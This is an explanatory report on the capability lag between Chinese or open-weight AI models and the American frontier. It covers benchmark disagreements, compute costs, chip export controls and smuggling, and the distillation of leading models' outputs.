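Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, including American ones. It earlier estimated that they trailed the best models by three months on average, or about 7 points on the index. With data up to May 2026, it raised the estimate to four months and 8 points for the period since January. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by 8 points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so the same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time.

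The scores are uncertain. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 came out three days later and scored 158.2, with an interval of 155.4 to 165.8. The order is still fairly certain despite the overlap, because errors in the shared tests probably push both scores the same way. But the intervals are too wide to measure the lag to a tenth of a month.

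CAISI generally finds longer lags. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the best Chinese model to date, but weaker on long software tasks than Claude Opus 4, then almost six months old. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and performed much like GPT-5. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which had been released six months before it.

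Other analysts put the same models much closer to the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models, matches each one to the first closed model that reached its score on the Artificial Analysis index. On the same index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old.

| Model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on another index |
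|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | about 8 months (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | about 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months (ECI) |

The newest figures fall between these extremes. Raschka compared models using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale across years. On December 3 the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that Hugging Face's autumn 2026 survey found the leading open models two to five months behind closed ones with similar scores. In September Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

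### Why the estimates disagree

One reason estimates of the gap differ is that some tests are public and others are secret. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%. On PortBench, an unpublished test built by CAISI in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA but trailed it by 19 points on PortBench.

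Training on the public questions may explain some of this, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The best models get nearly everything right on GPQA, so a stronger model can't score much higher. Rewriting a program takes many steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them. GPT-5.5 also scored far above DeepSeek on a public set of computer-security challenges, 71% to 32%, so keeping test questions secret can't be the whole explanation.

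Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent (carrying out tasks with tools), and that none tested very long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

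An index that concentrates on a few skills has a similar problem. In July, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by scaling01's count, and both are among the Chinese models' strengths. Their abilities are uneven, according to 凤凰网's figures from the Hugging Face survey. On DeepSWE, a software test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both solved 69% of the tasks, against 74% for the leader. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most of the open models scored below 10%. A developer who wants a coding assistant and a laboratory that wants help with research could reasonably disagree about whether China has caught up.

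Unreleased models make the true lag harder to know. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it and three and a half months before Fable 5 came out. A lag measured from Fable 5's release therefore misses more than three months in which Anthropic already had a model at least as good. Chinese developers must also have unreleased models in testing, which would shorten the lag. But scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add about a month to the real lag.

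Nearly all of these comparisons also ignore price. CAISI found only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that was about as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro and didn't cost significantly more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, and its overall score was slightly higher. So a buyer who couldn't afford the top American models had no reason to think of DeepSeek as eight months behind.

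### Whether to trust CAISI

CAISI's estimates need scrutiny because they are among the least favourable to China and come from the government of its main competitor. They are open to criticism on several grounds.

Outsiders can't inspect PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI that it is a fair test. CAISI also gives each field of ability equal weight, however few benchmarks cover it. Only one of the nine benchmarks it listed for DeepSeek V4 Pro tested abstract reasoning. That was the puzzle set ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, and it may have had a large effect on the eight-month figure. CAISI left abstract reasoning out when it assessed GLM-5.2, so the eight-month and six-month figures are not directly comparable.

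The one-parameter formula also simplifies by assuming that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well, whereas the ECI estimates how well each benchmark does so.

The test set-up also affects the scores. CAISI limited how much text a model could process on each long task, which may hurt models that need more reasoning to reach the same answer. It acknowledges that its scores on one well-known software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of set-up choices like this. CAISI used a special prompt that Z.ai recommends when it tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics, and the model scored 5 to 10% lower without it. For the July assessment, CAISI measured the American models' maximum capabilities by testing versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get.

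CAISI guarded against the more obvious errors. It committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't drop the ones where the Chinese model did well. It ran DeepSeek and GLM on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, since an outside hosting company might have run them badly. It also repeated some of the developers' own tests and got the same results, which suggests the models were working properly. It gave all models the same limits on the long tasks.

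These precautions make it unlikely that the gap CAISI found comes from careless testing or from picking results afterwards, but they can't show that CAISI tested the right mix of skills. Its number probably reflects how far behind a Chinese model is on long, unfamiliar tasks fairly well, and probably overstates the gap for a user with routine coding to do.

### What a few months are worth

A lag in months is easier to judge when converted into a difference in ability. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

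If a follower is on the same path as the leader but some months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

2<sup>lag ÷ doubling time</sup>

If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, a four-month lag reduces it by a factor of about 2.2 (2<sup>4/3.6</sup>), and an eight-month lag by a factor of about 4.7. METR found that the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so a follower four months behind would manage tasks of up to about 12 hours, and one eight months behind about 6 hours.

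The same lag in months means a larger capability gap when the leader is improving faster. Mozilla calculated that the 4.4-month lag it found amounted to a factor of 1.74 in time horizon, assuming that the best closed models doubled their time horizon every 5.5 months. At METR's newer, faster rate, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3.

| Lag | Factor if the leader doubles every 5.5 months | Factor if the leader doubles every 3.6 months |
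|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 4.7 |

The calculation is only a rough guide, since METR's tasks are mostly about software, where followers seem to be much closer than in science, judging by the Hugging Face figures. A factor of 2.2 also matters more to some users than to others. If a company's longest job takes a person three hours, both models may do it well enough.

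### Whether the gap is closing

The gap between open and closed models seems to have narrowed a lot on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the lag at 9.8 months at its widest, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and at two to three and a half months in 2026. scaling01 extended the trends on that index and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. Mozilla's fit also suggests that open models are catching up, as their time horizon was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

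On the ECI, by contrast, scaling01's trend lines never cross, and Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year (18 without Mythos Preview), compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. METR's figure of 3.6 months also suggests that the leaders have sped up since Mozilla made its calculation. Extending any of these lines more than a few months is risky, because one large release can change the slope.

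The lag shows no steady trend in Raschka's series, where Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Comparisons over several years are difficult because a test that was hard in 2023 is too easy to separate today's models. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore divides its history of open models into eras and uses different benchmarks for each.

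Followers have already overtaken the leaders at particular tasks. Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of website code based on developers' blind votes, and scaling01 rates it level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Followers came closest to a general lead in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was briefly second on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Willison, it was 2 points ahead of the best models OpenAI and Google were selling. Chinese developers have trailed the American leaders since 2023, usually by two to eight months, and no Chinese model has led overall in any of these series.

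## Computing power and money as barriers

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with much less computing power, so a latecomer doesn't need as much as the leaders have. How much it needs depends on its aim. Many rich states could afford the cluster for one model near the frontier. Staying there requires paying for constant experiments and a larger cluster every year, which very few developers can afford.

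### What one training run takes

An estimate of training compute needs four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer gets in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15 to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

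Nvidia's current B300 chip can do about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 B300s would therefore perform

10,000 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is about three fifths of 10<sup>26</sup>, California's threshold for a frontier model. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

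| 10,000 chips | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| B300, 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 6.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 147 days |
| B300, 16-bit, 15% utilisation | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 343 days |
| B300, 8-bit, 35% utilisation | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 73 days |
| H100, 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 334 days |

The 8-bit format doubles the speed, but the numbers are less precise, and developers have to stop rounding errors from spoiling the training.

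A B300 costs roughly $40,000, according to Epoch AI, so 10,000 would cost about $400 million, not counting the building. Renting is cheaper for a single run. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 80 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation. Denain and Wu assume a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would make the run cost $120 million to $240 million, though rents have risen since.

Several governments could pay that. Korea plans a national cluster of at least this scale. In November 2025 the US government authorised one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia each to buy up to 35,000 chips of this class. On the assumptions in the table's first row, 35,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

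That would be enough to train most of Anthropic's recent models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

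Mistral and Cohere have also stayed below 10<sup>26</sup>, yet their models are well behind Claude, so the size of the final run can't explain the whole difference. Anthropic must be getting more from each operation through better methods and data. Finding these takes a lot of computing power that isn't counted in the final run's total.

### The rest of the bill

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with less than 10% going to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

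In theory, a follower should need fewer experiments because it can see what worked for the leader. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Much of MiniMax's training budget went to video models, and without them its share falls to about 12%. The figures cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they show little about how much a follower saves.

Reinforcement learning adds a further expense, which a count of operations understates. The model has to write out its attempts piece by piece, which leaves much of each chip idle. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for this stage. At 10%, a developer needs three and a half times as many chip-hours for the same number of operations as at 35%. As more training moves to this stage, two models with equal training compute can differ greatly in cost.

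OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Serving users costs a lot, but it also brings in money for the next model. Followers earn much less this way. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A state-sponsored developer with few customers would need taxpayers to provide the kind of funding that OpenAI gets from subscribers and investors.

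Chips also lose their value to a frontier developer long before they stop working. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A cluster that made up 1% of the stock at the start of that year and kept all its chips made up about a third of 1% at the end. Electricity is another reason to replace old chips. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one, so an owner with a limited power connection could do much more computing by replacing its old chips.

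Together these costs are much larger than the price of a training run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing power in 2025 and has committed to about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, the $120 million to $240 million needed for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cover Anthropic's bill for one or two days.

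A government can use the same figures to make a rough budget. If it spends $200 million on a final run, and that is 10 to 23% of its computing bill for research, as at the three companies, the whole bill is about $0.9 billion to $2 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that working at the frontier costs 2 to 3.5 times as much each year as it did the year before. To hold the same relative position two years later, the government would need roughly $3.5 billion to $25 billion a year, not including the cost of serving users. That range is too wide for planning, but even at the low end, the bill about quadruples. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

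### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same theoretical speed. Its central estimates for December 2025 are:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

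The margins of error are large, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for cloud customers, advertising and other work. Even so, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would have needed only about 3% of Anthropic's capacity. Meta had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic but had no model in the leading group, so computing power alone doesn't put a developer at the frontier.

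China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, going by the smuggling estimates in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Many companies shared them, while OpenAI alone used almost as many. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

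A widely used set of national figures gives the United States 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It appears in Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025. Newer estimates give China less:

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known clusters of AI chips | about 75% | 15% |
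| Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025 | AI computing capacity | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips that companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | not given here | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that each country has received since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The 15% and 10% estimates use different methods, so the gap between them doesn't prove that China's share fell by a third. Epoch AI based the May 2025 figure on clusters it could identify, while the October figure comes from customs records and includes chips made in China. The ownership estimate of just over 5% is low partly because Epoch AI left out smuggled chips, which probably make up about a third of China's total. But Epoch AI also found that Chinese companies' share had declined over time.

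China looks much closer to the United States in total data centre capacity than in AI computing power. The consultancy BCG (2026) counts more than 50 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States, 31 in China and 12 in the EU, but many of these data centres run ordinary websites and company software. BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China.

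Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI 2026) put world computing capacity at about 17 million H100-equivalents. Europe's 5% share would be under 900,000, less than Anthropic alone used, and it is spread across many owners and purposes. Abecassis and colleagues argue that Europe and other middle powers could probably produce a frontier model within a few years if they pooled their existing and planned capacity, but that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

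### How chip supply works as a gate

A government with the money still has to get the chips, and the supply depends on a handful of companies. Nvidia's designs provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. All three rely on other companies to manufacture their chips. Stanford HAI notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography equipment, which prints the finest patterns onto silicon. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips so that data can reach the processor fast enough. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all of it.

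American technology is built into most of these steps, so the US government can set conditions on sales by foreign companies as well as American ones. It restricts exports of the best AI chips and advanced chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 it has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands doesn't let ASML sell EUV machines to China.

The United States has relaxed its rules on finished chips. In January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory, and is a generation older than the B300. But by mid-2026, according to BCG, the Chinese government was keeping large technology companies such as ByteDance from deploying newly permitted American chips, and it required state-funded data centres to use only domestic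 ones. It wants to guarantee a market for Chinese chipmakers, even if its AI developers have less computing power in the meantime.

The Council on Foreign Relations, which supports keeping US export controls on chips, calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is also about one and a half times China's whole stock at the end of 2025. Decisions in Washington and Beijing about chip sales can therefore change China's computing power faster than its own chip production can.

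Huawei's output shows how far those factories have to go. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In total computing power, Huawei's output would equal 0.88 million H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

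One cause is that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has no EUV machines. It has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million.

Memory is the tighter limit at the moment. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign HBM from before the December 2024 controls, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would be far lower, and Epoch AI splits the gap with Nvidia into two parts:

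- In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these give a gap of about 200 times.
- In 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much, because Chinese memory factories are growing quickly. But it should get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap would still be about 100 times.

Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Huawei's production in 2030 would be at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. Such forecasts can be wrong. Huawei already makes up for part of its chips' weakness by connecting far more of them into one system than Nvidia does, and China's electric-car makers grew faster than outsiders expected. However, making chips is more like making jet engines than making electric cars, because each generation builds on skills from the one before.

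Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Its later V4 model runs well on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek trained it at least partly on Nvidia chips. A country that wants independence from American hardware will therefore find it easier to run models on its own chips than to train them.

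Smuggling is one of two ways Chinese developers get around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records contain some traces of this. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

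Chinese developers can also rent chips in data centres outside China. According to Epoch AI, US rules generally allow this as long as the customer isn't on a sanctions list and the use isn't prohibited. Estimates of national computing power shares that count chips by location leave this capacity out of China's total, so they understate how much Chinese developers have. But Washington could block these rentals much more easily than it can stop smuggling, because the cloud companies know who their customers are.

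Most other latecomers can buy Nvidia's chips openly, but they too depend on American policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips going to about 150 countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect. No such cap applied to those countries afterwards, but the US could still impose one.

### Shortages of memory and electricity

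Buyers with permission still have to compete for scarce supplies. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) estimated that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year and reported that even this wasn't enough to meet demand. BCG later expected the top American technology companies to make more than $800 billion in capital investments in 2026. Their Chinese counterparts spent $63 billion in 2025.

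Memory is now the most expensive part of an AI chip, accounting for 63% of component costs, up from 52% in early 2024. Because memory is costly and in short supply, Nvidia plans to put less of it in its 2027 flagship chip than it had intended. Rents for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A latecomer that ordered its first large cluster this year therefore paid more than one that ordered earlier, and it had less bargaining power than customers who buy hundreds of thousands of chips at a time.

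Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about as much power as 1.5 million American homes use. A latecomer would need about $72 billion to build that much, and connecting it to the grid can take years. BCG mentions delays in Japan and the United States. OpenAI would be well ahead again by the time the latecomer's data centres opened, since some outside forecasters expect it to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026.

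A country that can't get the best chips also has to spend more on power for the same amount of computing. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, whereas OpenAI's data centres averaged about 920. China can partly make up for weak chips by building more power stations, but a small country with an overloaded grid can't.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the cost of construction by renting most of their computing power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year for the whole of one large data centre and part of another. A latecomer could also rent, and for one training run this would probably be sensible. But a sovereign model gives a government less independence if it runs on rented foreign machines.

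### Whether falling costs let followers in

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, because chips get cheaper and developers find more efficient ways to train. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year from now. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do that in about 56 days, and the rent would fall from $120–240 million to $20–40 million.

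As an example of such savings, Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, gets comparable results on several benchmarks. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expected frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year. On this view, a latecomer can enter cheaply by waiting.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency widens access to AI capabilities without removing the leader's advantage. They separate two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer do more with the computing power it already has, so those with the most computing power can reach new capabilities first.

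A simple calculation turns this into months. "Effective compute" here means operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the leader has a fixed multiple of the follower's computing power, and both improve their methods equally fast, then

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

A sixfold annual gain in efficiency multiplies effective compute by 6 each year without any new chips. If both sides also quadruple their computing power every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, effective compute grows by a factor of 24 a year.

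| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if only efficiency improves | Lag if compute also quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 100 times | 31 months | 17 months |

In every case the lag stays the same from year to year, so the follower stays close behind but doesn't catch up. Faster progress shortens the lag in months, but the leader stays ahead by the same multiple.

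Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the leaders have about ten times as much computing power as many Chinese and open-model developers. The table gives a nine-month lag for a gap that size, but most measured lags are two to eight months. Either the real gap in useful computing power is smaller, or the followers benefit from something the leaders don't. The article suggests that training on the leaders' outputs narrows the gap severalfold. A threefold advantage would cut the lag to four months, close to Epoch AI's measured average for open-weight models. The match may be partly luck, since nobody knows the growth rates precisely.

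The result also depends on the follower's computing power growing as fast as the leader's. If the leader's grows fourfold a year and the follower's grows 2.5-fold, a tenfold advantage becomes 16-fold after one year and 26-fold after two, and the lag gets longer. The limits on Chinese chips make this plausible, although in April Epoch AI thought the overall gap had probably not changed much yet.

Gains in efficiency don't always help leaders and followers equally. Some methods, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, save proportionally more in larger training runs and so favour the leaders. But a developer short of chips has more reason to try a risky method that might save a lot of them, and it loses less if the attempt fails. Epoch AI's article concludes that followers probably can't overcome a tenfold disadvantage this way, but it doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

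How much the performance effect matters depends on the frontier premium, which is the best models' advantage over cheap ones. That advantage matters most in fields where whoever has the best model wins, such as finding flaws in an opponent's software before the opponent repairs them.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because developers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, and a developer with more chips can run more of them.

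## Copying the leaders through published research, hired staff and model outputs

Much of what the leaders learn from their experiments leaks out, because researchers publish papers and change jobs, and paying customers can collect a model's answers. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether these leaks could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Ho considered three routes: a follower can find better methods of its own, reproduce the leaders' discoveries, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. A route closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

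### Finding new methods and reproducing old ones

Developers with few chips have found good methods. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs for long texts. It also devised GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power because it compares several answers to the same question instead of training a second model to judge them. But DeepSeek published both, so the leaders could use them too. Most of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Ho concedes that these ideas may not have needed huge clusters, but still expects the richer companies to find new methods faster. Of the three routes, only inventing new methods could put a follower ahead, and it doesn't clearly favour followers.

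Reproducing a discovery is quicker than making it, because the follower knows it can be done. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts protein shapes, a small academic team came close to matching its performance within seven months, using only a rough public description. By Epoch AI's estimates, the team's system scored 80.3% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and took about half as much computing power to train.

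A follower that reproduces a method still has to train a model with it. If the training run takes three months, a follower that understood everything on the day of the leader's release will finish three months behind. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their weights. MiniMax and Z.ai have read the leaders' papers but have still had to pay for their own experiments. Ho doubts that copying the leaders comes close to closing a tenfold gap.

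### How distillation works

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because the leader has no better model to learn from. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems, that exercise the skills its own model lacks.
2. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them, ideally showing its intermediate reasoning.
3. The developer discards bad answers. Software can check code and mathematics, and a model can grade the rest.
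4. The weaker model, the student, trains on what remains, learning to predict the teacher's answers token by token.
5. The student then usually goes through reinforcement learning.

Strictly speaking, distillation means something narrower. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the original method trains the student to match all of them. It does so by minimising

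−Σ p<sub>teacher</sub>(token) × ln p<sub>student</sub>(token)

where the sum runs over every token the model knows. If the teacher gives "so" 60%, "therefore" 30% and "hence" 10%, the student learns all three numbers. A customer of a closed model normally sees only the word that the teacher picked. Training on that word alone still works, but each example carries less information.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how far this could go. It had its reasoning model R1 generate about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens in all, and trained smaller models on them. Epoch AI compares the results for students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

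| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of the teacher's ability, although the teacher, R1, is much bigger than the table suggests. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The smallest student could still solve much of the MATH set but kept little of the teacher's ability on GPQA, where guessing among four choices gives 25%.

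In DeepSeek's tests, a small model learned more from R1's solutions than from its own trial and error. According to DeepSeek's paper on R1, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the model trained on those examples.

How much computing power distillation saves depends on the test. Ho found that it cut the pretraining needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score a hundredfold or more. A state that wants only a mathematics model could save a great deal, but savings across a wide range of skills are smaller. Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. Ho's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold is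 based on mixed evidence like this.

### Why the student stays behind

A follower can't copy a model from its outputs until the leader lets people use it. By then the leader's staff have often had the model for weeks and are working on the next one. The follower still has to collect answers, train its own model on them and test the result.

A student model can beat its teacher at particular tasks, for example when its developer keeps only the teacher's best outputs, combines several teachers or adds reinforcement learning. But these gains come from the developer's own work, which requires chips and skilled staff, and the leader can do the same work starting from a better model.

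The leader can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had found no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public couldn't use. Keeping a model private costs the leader revenue, so the leader is more likely to restrict the models it considers most dangerous or most useful for its own research.

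Even when a latecomer can buy access to a leading model and train its own model on the outputs, the new model may do well on familiar tests and worse on other tasks. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, are weaker at recalling facts than its larger ones. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects AI newsletter, argues that a model also needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks. A latecomer would have to build the system for that training itself.

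### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts, one of which managed more than 20,000 at once.

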